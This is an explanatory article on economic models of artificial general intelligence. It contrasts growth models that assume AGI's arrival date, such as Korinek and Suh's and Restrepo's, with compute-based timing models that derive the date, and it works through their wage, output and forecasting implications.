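# Economic models that assume the date of AGI and models that derive it

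## Assuming the date of AGI and deriving it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task humans can. Economists and AI researchers build mathematical models of how it might arrive and how it would affect growth, wages and employment. Some models assume that AGI arrives in a given year, such as 2035, and calculate how output and pay would change before and after it. Others start from spending on chips and research into better algorithms, and calculate the year in which AI becomes able to perform every task. Both kinds draw on the same growth theory and often produce similar charts, but a model that assumes the date provides no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

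Economists call a quantity exogenous if its value comes from outside the model and endogenous if the model's equations determine it. *Economic Models*, Ouliaris's introduction for the International Monetary Fund, describes exogenous variables as inputs that a model does not need to explain, such as tax rates and the weather. The label depends on the model. Rainfall is exogenous in a model of wheat prices and endogenous in a model of the atmosphere.

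The arrival date is the date when AGI or full automation of tasks occurs in an economic model. A conditional model takes that date, or the path of AI capability that leads to it, as exogenous. A timing model makes the date endogenous by deriving it from other quantities, such as spending and research.

A model that assumes the date of AGI can still derive a great deal. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) sets full automation at five or twenty years from the start and derives output, wages and the capital stock along the way. This is legitimate, just as economists routinely study what a new value-added tax would do to an economy without predicting whether parliament will pass it. It would only be a mistake to read the five or twenty years as a finding.

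### Three building blocks

Conditional models and timing models share much of their machinery, beginning with the idea that an economy makes its output from many tasks. In the usual formula, y(i) is the amount of task i that workers or machines perform, s(i) is the weight of that task, and A is general productivity:

Y = A × [ sum of s(i) × y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, scarce tasks hold back output. For two tasks of equal weight, with σ = ½ and A = 1, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂). If both tasks start at the same level and machines increase the first a thousandfold while the second stays the same, output does not quite double.

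The automated share is the fraction of tasks that machines can perform at a given time. Its effect depends on σ, which measures how easily tasks can replace each other. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, includes the extreme case in which tasks cannot replace each other at all. In that case, if machines do a share f of the work almost instantly and people move to the rest, the work goes 1/(1−f) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of the work doubles the speed, 90 percent multiplies it by ten and 99 percent by a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so a small disagreement about whether AI will ever do them can lead to a large disagreement about growth.

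Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. They use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a simple yardstick, and estimate a 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026.

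Davidson treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar, and dollars spent. Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in powers of ten. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that hardware per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment by 2.5 and algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. In powers of ten, the three contribute 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48 a year, which add up to roughly one. They stress that each factor is uncertain, though hardware is perhaps the least so.

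According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run, so a single number for software progress hides this variation. An earlier estimate was a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for a small run of 10^16 operations could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law (the regular improvement of computer chips) over the same period. A forecaster who extends the past trend in efficiency is therefore also assuming that training runs will keep growing.

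To get from effective compute to AGI, modelers must assume a training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. As effective compute rises toward this requirement, the share of tasks that are automated rises toward one. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, and acknowledges that the model leaves out the availability and quality of training data.

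The remaining building block is research with diminishing returns. Write S for software efficiency and R for research effort, which may stand for researchers, money or computing power for experiments. The basic law, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ)

The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ governs how much additional effort helps at a given moment, and it is below one if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ governs how the level already reached affects further progress. If φ is positive, each further advance takes more effort because researchers have made the easy discoveries first. A negative φ would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

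Numbers make the law easier to grasp. Set θ, λ and φ all to one and hold effort at one. When S is 1, it grows at a rate of 100 percent a year. When S has reached 2, the rate is 50 percent, and at 4 it is 25 percent. Software still improves by the same absolute amount each year, but the proportional gain shrinks. To keep the proportional gain steady, effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles. More generally, steady growth requires R^λ to rise exactly as fast as S^φ, so over the long run:

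growth of software = (λ/φ) × growth of research effort

Growth theorists call this semi-endogenous growth. In the model, research produces technical progress, but progress slows if research effort stays constant, so long-run progress depends on growth in that effort. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same, as long as one counts only the effect of past discoveries on new ones.

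With AI, software could supply its own research effort. If AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes θ × S^(λ−φ), which increases as S grows only if λ is larger than φ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this comparison as a single number, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if the number is below one, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly one, and accelerates for as long as it stays above one.

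### One example, worked both ways

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. That is a distance of six powers of ten. If effective compute grows by one power of ten a year, AGI arrives in six years:

years to AGI = distance in powers of ten ÷ yearly growth in powers of ten

Davidson does the same division for the time between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Four powers of ten, at half a power a year, take about eight years. The six-year example doesn't use anything about the world to explain the date. Choosing the requirement and the growth rate determines the date, so it is equivalent to assuming the date directly.

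Deriving the date requires knowing where the growth in effective compute comes from. Suppose rising spending contributes 0.4 powers of ten a year, as in the figures of Genewein and colleagues, and cheaper computation and better algorithms contribute the other 0.6. Spending then grows 2.5-fold every year and must reach about 250 times today's level for AGI to arrive in six years. Perhaps nobody will pay that much. If spending stops rising now, effective compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year and AGI takes ten years.

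There is a range in between. Suppose investors will pay at most ten times today's amount. Spending then contributes one of the six powers of ten needed, the other five come at 0.6 a year, and AGI arrives after eight years and four months. With a ceiling of a hundred times today's amount, it arrives after six years and eight months. An economist who can explain the ceiling, from the profits that investors expect or from the size of the economy, has derived a date. One who picks a ceiling without explaining it has still made an assumption, but people can compare it with budgets and balance sheets.

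Spending accounts for an even larger share of compute growth in current trends than in the example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year. Performance per dollar of AI chips grows by 0.17 powers of ten a year, and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, or 0.54 powers of ten. So about three quarters of the growth in physical compute comes from developers spending more.

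If spending stops, even ten years may be too early an estimate, because it assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the research law and assumes that computing power for experiments is the only research effort that counts. In the long run, the growth rate of software is then proportional to that of compute. If the remaining 0.6 powers of ten a year in the example consist of 0.2 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms, physical compute grew by 0.6 a year before the stop (0.4 from spending and 0.2 from cheaper computation) and grows by 0.2 afterwards. Algorithmic progress also falls to a third of its earlier rate, from 0.4 to 0.13, so the total is one third of a power of ten a year. Six powers of ten then take eighteen years, or somewhat less because research takes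 time to settle at the slower pace.

Whitfill and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows around 2028. They used a much narrower milestone than AGI, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, which METR calls the time horizon. They project that AI will succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. For success 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

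Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found roughly the relation between compute and time horizon that the theory requires, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They do not consider the test decisive and describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. The delays also depend on their assumption that AI systems doing research cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If AI can do so, the same halt in spending might delay AGI by much less than the ten years in the example.

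### How errors reach the date

Nobody knows the training requirement, so it helps that an error in it reaches the date by a simple route. At steady growth:

error in years = error in the requirement, in powers of ten ÷ yearly growth in powers of ten

Suppose a model assumes that AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, but it really needs a hundred million times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI arrives two years later than the model predicted; if it grows about fourfold a year, AGI arrives three years and four months later. Fast growth keeps the error in the date relatively small, which is why such rough guesses can yield usable dates.

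When growth changes along the way, the rule should use the rate at which effective compute is growing around the time it crosses the requirement. In the case where spending may rise only tenfold, growth has dropped to 0.6 powers of ten a year by then, so raising the requirement by one more power of ten delays AGI by a year and eight months, even though growth in the early years was a full power of ten a year. If automated research is speeding up growth as the requirement comes near, the same increase adds very little delay. In models with a strong acceleration at the end, the date of AGI is therefore not very sensitive to the requirement, but it is much more sensitive to whatever produces the acceleration.

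Errors in the growth rate instead scale the whole waiting time, so if growth is half as fast as the forecaster thought, AGI takes twice as long. The growth rate of software is hard to estimate. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reach the same capability with different amounts of training compute, the yearly reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median around 10. With another 0.6 powers of ten a year from spending and cheaper computation, the six powers of ten in the example take nearly seven years at the low end, under four at the median and under two at the high end. The extremes come from single comparisons, and the paper treats the method as quite unreliable because the data are few. Still, at the median the date comes nearly two years sooner than with the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues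 use.

A wrong date can do less damage to a conditional model, depending on how the model is used. A claim that wages would follow a certain path if full automation came in twenty years can be right even if full automation comes in ten. But a forecast of wages in 2040 based on the same model also depends on the date being right.

### Degrees of assumption

Few models use a date of AGI that the author simply picked or one that rests on no judgment. Models differ in how many steps separate their assumptions from the date.

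| What the modeler assumes | What the model then determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Growth, wages, capital | A scenario that opens with AGI in 2035 |
| The path of AI capability | Output, wages, capital | Korinek and Suh |
| The supply of compute and of human researchers | Software efficiency, the automated share, the date | METR |
| How fast people raise spending | Software, hardware, output, the date | Davidson |
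| The training requirement and the goals of whoever invests | Investment, software, hardware, output, the date | *GATE* |

Forecasters have worked down this list over several decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a timing model that assumes its supply of compute, traces this line of work back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the brain's computing speed with the trend in computer speeds. In 1988 Moravec expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report replaced the brain's speed with the computation needed to train something like a brain, and added algorithmic progress. Davidson and Epoch AI then modeled the research behind that progress, including the research AI itself would do.

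According to the AI Futures Project, simply extending the past trend in time horizons misses three things. Shortages of chips, investment, energy or researchers may slow the trend, while AI that does AI research would speed it up. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially even without automated research, since AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. METR's note leaves out this last effect to stay conservative. It includes automated research but only partly captures a slowdown in inputs, because its author enters the future supply of compute by hand. In a model like this, higher profits from AI don't lead to more data centers. *GATE* includes this response by choosing each year's investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

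None of these models explains the training requirement or its equivalent. In *GATE* it is an input that the user can change. METR's equivalent is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks in AI research, a much narrower milestone than AGI. METR bases its value on a rough judgment of how much of that work AI was already doing in January 2026. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are guesses. A model that explains more also tends to have more of these values to guess, which is partly why METR wrote its note. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

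## Growth theory that takes the arrival of AGI as given

Growth theory explains how an economy's output changes over decades as people save, build machines and improve technology. Economists can study AGI by adding a rule for how fast machines become able to do people's work. Korinek and Suh chose a rule that lets machines do all of it after five or twenty years, and found that wages collapse before that date. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumed only that AGI arrives at some point and that computing power keeps growing, and found that workers as a group earn more than they would in an economy where computers do none of the work. These results are compatible because Korinek and Suh compare wages with their earlier level, while Restrepo compares them with wages in an economy without that automation.

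### Ranking tasks by complexity

Korinek and Suh break all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of computation each takes. An automation index, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. Machines can do every task up to the index, which together make up a share f of all tasks, and only people can do the rest.

The index grows at a constant rate g, which Korinek and Suh motivate with Moore's law. Nothing in the model affects g. If people invest ten times as much, the economy gets more machines, but machines don't become able to do any new task sooner.

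How fast f rises also depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. In one version, task complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so some always remain. In the other, complexity has a ceiling, which the index reaches on a definite date. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, connects the two versions to two views of the human brain. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have kept moving to more complex work as machines took over simpler work, which suggests there may be no ceiling. But if the brain is a computing device with biological limits, there must be a most complex task it can do.

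The date of AGI enters the model through the ceiling. Korinek and Suh set the ceiling at whatever level the index will have reached after T years:

maximum complexity = I₀ × e^(gT)

Here I₀ is the index at the start. T is 20 in the baseline AGI scenario and 5 in the aggressive one. Both numbers come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who conjectured in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Counting from the paper's release in March 2024, AGI would arrive in 2044 in the baseline scenario and in 2029 in the aggressive one.

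Korinek and Suh assume T, the time until full automation, and calculate the ceiling from it, so the growth rate of computing, g, does not affect the date. If g were twice as high, the calculated ceiling would be higher too, and full automation would still take twenty years. A timing model would instead estimate the ceiling and solve the same equation for T.

Korinek estimated in 2023 that business as usual, AGI in twenty years and AGI in five years each had a probability above 10 percent, and stressed how uncertain these estimates were. Korinek's 2024 slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, kept the 10 percent threshold and shortened the fastest scenario to three to five years. Korinek based these figures on judgment and did not derive them from the model.

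### When labor stops being scarce

The tasks combine into output through the formula from the previous section, with elasticity of substitution σ. If firms spread capital (machines, buildings, computers) evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the rest, output is:

Y = A × [ K^((σ−1)/σ) × f^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−f)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the capital stock, L the number of workers and A general productivity. Korinek and Suh use σ = ½ in their simulations, which makes the formula much simpler:

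Y = A ÷ [ f²/K + (1−f)²/L ]

Korinek and Suh start with f = 0.608, K = 4.6, L = 1 and A = 0.5. The first term in the brackets is then 0.080 and the second 0.154, so output is 0.5 ÷ 0.234, or about 2.14. The wage is the output that one more unit of labor would add. With σ = ½ and L = 1, it equals Y² × (1−f)² ÷ A, or about 1.40. The labor share, the part of total income that goes to workers, is therefore 1.40 ÷ 2.14, or 66 percent. Korinek and Suh chose f and K to produce this share, so the 61 percent value for f does not measure how much work machines do today.

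The formula holds only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor. Otherwise firms would do better to move some workers into automated tasks. The switch happens when the automated share reaches:

threshold = K ÷ (K + L)

With the starting values, this threshold is 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82 percent. Past it, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people work on the same tasks as machines, so one unit of labor is worth one unit of capital, and output is A × (K + L). Each unit of labor or capital earns A, which is 0.5, so the wage is 64 percent below where it started. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, so labor loses its scarcity at the same automated share even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

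Before the threshold, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, and higher output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. For a fixed capital stock, the first effect is larger early on, so wages rise from A, their level when machines do nothing, to a peak. The second effect then becomes larger, and wages fall back to A by the point where labor is no longer scarce.

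With K = 4.6, wages peak at an automated share of about 58 percent. The simulations start at 61 percent, so further automation lowers wages unless people also build more machines.

Wages can fall suddenly. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before machines do 91 percent. Korinek used this example again in a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, to show that automation could help workers for a long time and then abruptly hurt them. If so, a forecaster can't conclude from rising wages that a collapse is unlikely.

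### The race between automation and capital

More capital raises both wages and the threshold. In the model, households choose how much to save to maximize the value of their consumption over time, so capital is endogenous but automation isn't. Wages depend on whether capital or automation grows faster.

Korinek and Suh derive how much investment would keep wages constant. With their starting values, the capital stock must grow by about 0.044 units for each percentage point of tasks that machines take over. In the business-as-usual scenario, the automated share rises by 0.4 points in the first year, which requires new investment of 0.8 percent of output. If AGI is twenty years away, the share rises by 2 points a year and the required investment is 4 percent of output. If AGI is five years away, the share rises by nearly 8 points a year and the required investment is 16 percent, on top of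 the 22 percent of output that replaces worn-out machines.

The investment needed to keep wages from falling grows as fewer tasks are left for humans. In the twenty-year scenario, once machines do 80 percent of tasks, an economy with 7 units of capital would need to invest 19 percent of its output on top of replacing worn-out capital.

If there is no most complex task, the race can go on forever. Labor stays scarce as long as K/L is larger than f/(1−f). When f is close to one, f/(1−f) grows at the automation rate, which is the yearly rate at which the remaining human tasks shrink. So capital has to grow at least that fast. The most that households will sustain in the long run is:

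maximum growth of capital = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η

Here ρ is people's impatience, 4 percent a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, 10 percent. The parameter η is 2, and a higher value means that people are less willing to postpone consumption. The result is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 18 percent a year. The long run then has three cases:

| Automation rate | Long-run wage growth | Labor share |
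|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 percent a year | Automation rate ÷ (1−σ) | Settles at a constant level |
| 9 to 18 percent a year | (18 percent − automation rate) ÷ σ | Falls toward zero |
| Above 18 percent a year | None, and wages fall to A | Falls toward zero |

At low rates, faster automation raises wage growth, from 2 percent a year at an automation rate of 1 percent to 18 percent at a rate of 9 percent. Beyond that, capital can't keep up, and at a rate of 12 percent wages grow by only 12 percent a year. In the paper's proposition for this middle case, the labor share rises to one. That must be a slip, because wages grow more slowly than output in this case, and in the appendix proof capital takes all income in the limit.

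If complexity has a ceiling, wages always collapse. As the date T approaches, f/(1−f) goes to infinity and no finite amount of capital can match it, so wages must fall to A by year T, however much people save. The collapse follows from the assumed ceiling, and the assumed date only sets the latest time at which it can happen.

In the abstract of Korinek and Suh's paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) website, wages rise forever if automation is slow enough, while in another version they do so if there are enough very complex tasks. These are the same condition, since the automation rate depends both on how fast the index grows and on how quickly the number of tasks falls as complexity rises. As of August 2026, the NBER listed no published version, and the only versions in the paper's catalog entry date from 2024.

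### The four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate the economy under four assumptions about the tasks that remain for people:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year, never reach zero | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Reach zero in year 20 | Growth rises to 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
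| AGI in 5 years | Reach zero in year 5 | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly, never reach zero | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

In the five-year scenario, the automated share starts at 61 percent and rises by 7.8 percentage points a year, so without any new capital it would pass the 82 percent threshold after 2.7 years. In the simulation, the collapse comes after about three years, so saving hardly delays it.

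Saving matters more in the twenty-year scenario. Without new capital, labor would stop being scarce after about eleven years. But if the capital stock has doubled to a little over 9 by year 15, when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, labor is still scarce. Wages therefore depend on the speed of automation as well as its endpoint, so two forecasters who agree that AGI is coming can disagree about wages in the decade before it.

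In the bout-of-automation scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but laws or customs keep a long tail of tasks for people. Wages at first fall much as they do in the five-year scenario, so an economist who saw them collapse in year three could not tell from that alone whether the collapse would last. Capital then catches up, labor becomes scarce again around year nine, and wages resume their growth.

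Growth after AGI is 18 percent, the same rate that limits capital in the race. Once machines can do everything, output is A × (K + L), and labor's contribution becomes negligible as capital accumulates. Each unit of capital then produces 0.5 units of output a year, and the usual rule for saving gives growth of (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η. This expression doesn't include T, g or f, so growth would settle at 18 percent whether AGI took five years or two hundred.

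The growth rate depends on A, the amount a unit of capital produces in a year. If A were 0.4, growth would be 13 percent, and at 0.6 it would be 23 percent. In his lecture, Korinek suggests thinking about growth in terms of how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves, which is just under four years at 18 percent. He also admits to having no idea whether growth of 20 or 50 percent is more likely.

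The arrival date does affect the level of output. Delaying the start of 18 percent growth by one year leaves the economy up to 16 percent smaller in every later year. The gap is smaller if the economy grows during the delay.

Korinek describes the results as an illustration of possibilities and lists reasons the real transition could be slower, including regulation, chip shortages and the time organizations need to change. Other economists use the simulations for comparison. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, compares them with its most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

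### Scarce materials, human choices and automated research

The basic model lets people build capital without limit. Korinek and Suh also try a version in which production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10 percent of income. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages now peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Capital stops growing once its return has fallen to ρ + δ, or 0.14, and wages fall to the same level. This is a serious problem for the optimistic case, in which an endless supply of complex tasks protects workers, because that protection works only if capital can keep growing.

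Another version separates what machines can do from what people let them do. Society may prefer human priests, judges or lawmakers even when machines are as good. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, a government that cared only about long-run wage growth would choose an automation rate of 9 percent a year. In the twenty-year scenario, it would leave automation alone until about year 14 and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing at up to 18 percent a year, but the economy would eventually lose nearly all of its potential output. In this version AGI can arrive on schedule without wages collapsing, so knowing when machines will be capable of all work is not enough to predict wages.

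The basic model also lets firms move capital freely between tasks, but in reality a factory press can't run a language model. If machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks but the chips for them don't exist yet, people keep doing the work at first. Wages then decline as firms add chips, and recover somewhat after the chips have replaced everyone in those tasks. Chips earn unusually high returns during the shortage and ordinary returns after it. Workers can also differ in the most complex task they can handle. The index then overtakes them one after another, and those above it may see their pay rise while everyone below it earns A.

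The extension with automated research changes the results most. In the basic model A is constant, so wages after AGI stay at 0.5 forever. Korinek and Suh now let research raise A, and let machines do a growing share of research. To keep the mathematics manageable, they set σ to one. Write f_R for the share of research tasks that machines can do, and φ, as in the previous section, for how much harder each advance becomes as technology improves. Output goes to infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity, once:

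f_R > φ × (1 − f)

Growth can accelerate because of a feedback loop between capital and technology. Suppose capital grows at a steady rate k. Because people still do a share 1−f of production, additional capital runs into diminishing returns, and technology has to improve at a rate of (1−f) × k to offset them. Growing capital in research improves technology at a rate of f_R × k ÷ φ. If this exceeds the required rate, capital grows faster, which speeds up research further, and the growth rate keeps rising.

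If φ is 2, ideas get harder to find quite quickly, and machines that do 80 percent of production must also do more than 40 percent of research to set off the explosion. If they do 95 percent of production, 10 percent of research is enough. Korinek and Suh take the proof from Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models with advanced AI.

Wages never fall below A, so they now go to infinity along with output, even if they collapsed earlier. In the paper's simulation, the singularity comes shortly after year ten. Korinek and Suh think that automated research and scarce resources will probably both matter, but they don't combine them in one model, so it remains an open question whether wages eventually recover from the collapse or fall further.

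Although technology is now endogenous, the automation index still grows at the assumed rate g. Research in the model makes every machine more productive but never enables machines to do new tasks, so output can approach infinity without AGI arriving any earlier. The year of the singularity is a result of the calculation, but it depends on the automation path that Korinek and Suh assume.

### What follows from AGI alone

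Restrepo's chapter for an NBER volume assumes that AGI arrives and that the economy's total compute, Q, grows without limit. The model doesn't require a particular path of automation. Each kind of work has a compute requirement, α, the amount of computation that replaces one unit of human work. If computers can't do the work, α is infinite. The arrival of AGI means that α becomes finite for every kind of work by some date, which may differ from one kind to the next.

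This notion of AGI covers all work, including physical labor and therapy, which Restrepo thinks enough computation could replace. But it requires only that computers could do each job at some finite cost, which may be so high that nobody would pay it.

Which jobs computers take over depends on whether the work is bottleneck or supplementary. Output can't increase forever unless bottleneck work increases too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as examples. The economy could keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, which perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and literature. Restrepo shows that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

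Comparative advantage, the principle that people and computers should each specialize in what they do relatively best, would not leave any bottleneck work to people alone. If people alone did some of that work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded. Additional compute would then be worth more in that work than anywhere else, and the economy would move compute there.

Once that has happened, compute and labor no longer multiply each other's value. They simply add up. When all work is bottleneck work, output approaches:

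Y = A × (Q + compute that would replace all workers)

A is now the output from one unit of compute. To see why the formula is a sum, suppose that replacing an hour of a person's most demanding work takes 1,000 units of compute, and that each unit produces 5 cents of output. An hour of human work then frees 1,000 units for other uses, so it is worth $50. It is still worth $50 if the economy has a million times more compute, because output is proportional to compute and each unit still adds 5 cents. People who do supplementary work that is not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

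Output therefore grows as fast as compute, while wages level off. Labor's share of income approaches zero even if no one's pay falls. If workers are equivalent to 100 units of compute and computers supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. After computer capacity doubles ten times, they receive about 0.1% of income at the same wage.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how far away this limit is. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, eight billion people are equivalent to between 80,000 and 8 million times the world's current compute. Even if compute grew tenfold every two years, reaching that level would take ten to fourteen years. Better algorithms could shorten this time by reducing the computation needed to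 replace a person. Restrepo considers 10^54 operations per second possible in the very long run, and the human contribution would then be vanishingly small.

Restrepo also extends the model to science. If compute grows at a constant rate and does both production and research, the long-run growth of output is:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The parameter β plays the same role as φ above. If β is one and compute grows 20 percent a year, output grows 40 percent a year, and half of that growth comes from better technology. An economy that divides compute optimally between the two uses puts more into science at first and less later. With Korinek and Suh's values for impatience and η, science eventually gets 24 percent of compute in this example.

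Restrepo's model produces no singularity, even though computers do all the essential research. The result differs from Korinek and Suh's because of a different assumption about where machines come from. In Korinek and Suh's model, people use output to build capital, so better technology leads to more machines and more research. In Restrepo's, compute grows at an assumed rate however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. The model rules that out by assumption, so it is weak evidence against explosive growth.

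### Whether workers gain

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. In the proof's thought experiment, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI, produces everything the old way, and earns the old wages. No such rearrangement can raise output in a competitive economy, so these workers must already produce, and earn, at least that much outside the zone.

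Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no compute. Korinek and Suh's model gives the same result for that comparison, with wages equal to A whether machines do none of the tasks or all of them. But Korinek and Suh start their simulations near the peak between those extremes, where machines do 61 percent of tasks and the wage is nearly three times A. Workers in that economy have a lot to lose from full automation, because much of their pay comes from being the only ones who can do the remaining tasks.

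Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo's proof doesn't cover that comparison, which is the one that matters to most people. They cite research in which wages fell when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of their work.

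The proof also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production requires land or energy, a zone without AI would have to compete for them with a much richer economy. Restrepo concedes this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource is less reassuring, since wages end up equal to a return on capital of 0.14.

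### The path to the limit

Shifting every arrival date in Restrepo's model by thirty years would not change the limit. The results are therefore robust to errors about timing, but they don't describe any particular decade. To study the transition, Restrepo compares two extreme cases, treating all work as bottleneck work for simplicity.

In one case, computers could already do a job, but there is too little compute to make automating it worthwhile. Automation then spreads gradually as compute grows. Pay may fall for a while for workers with a particular skill as they move to other tasks, but total wages rise throughout.

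In the other case, compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, so firms automate each job as soon as a program can do it. Employment in that job drops at once, and pay can jump up or down. When computers become able to do the last task that a group of workers could do, the group's wage always drops, because its workers lose the premium for being irreplaceable. Total wages can fall too.

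Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios resemble the second case. While labor is scarce, firms automate each task as soon as the index passes it, and wages collapse when labor loses the same premium. So a forecaster who knew the exact date of AGI would still need to know whether there would be enough compute to put it to work then.

Thompson and colleagues also question the definition of AGI. Sports fans, for example, want to watch people compete, so it is hard to see how any amount of compute could replace an athlete. Thompson and colleagues don't think this undermines the growth results, because output can grow without limit as long as computers can do a set of tasks sufficient for growth. On this view, rapid growth doesn't require full AGI and could begin before machines can do everything.

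Another objection is to the assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all labor and compute doubles output. Rare earth minerals could prevent that, and so could people's tastes. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment, and some goods are valuable only because others don't have them. Some people may also value work for its own sake. Restrepo's formula combines production and consumers' preferences in a single function, so the results hold exactly only if none of these factors is present.

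Their most important objection for anyone interested in dates is that compute doesn't grow by itself. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4 percent a year in 2015–2018. Performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 and by 8 percent in 2008–2013. On Epoch AI's figures, the performance per dollar of specialized AI chips still rises by about 48 percent a year. But Thompson and colleagues expect these chips to meet the same physical limits, and algorithms have theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress slowed, more compute would require proportionally more spending.

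People would then build computers only where they were cheaper than workers. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for some tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If costs fall too slowly, investors may stop adding capacity. Compute would then stay bounded, contrary to Restrepo's second premise, and the economy would never reach the limit even though AGI existed.

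## Numerical scenarios for the economy under assumed AI progress

Governments and employers want numbers for the next few years, so economists assume how far AI will have advanced by a certain year and calculate the effects on output, pay and jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, applies this method to the United States up to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment barely changes. In the most extreme, GDP is 32 percent larger and unemployment reaches 12 percent.

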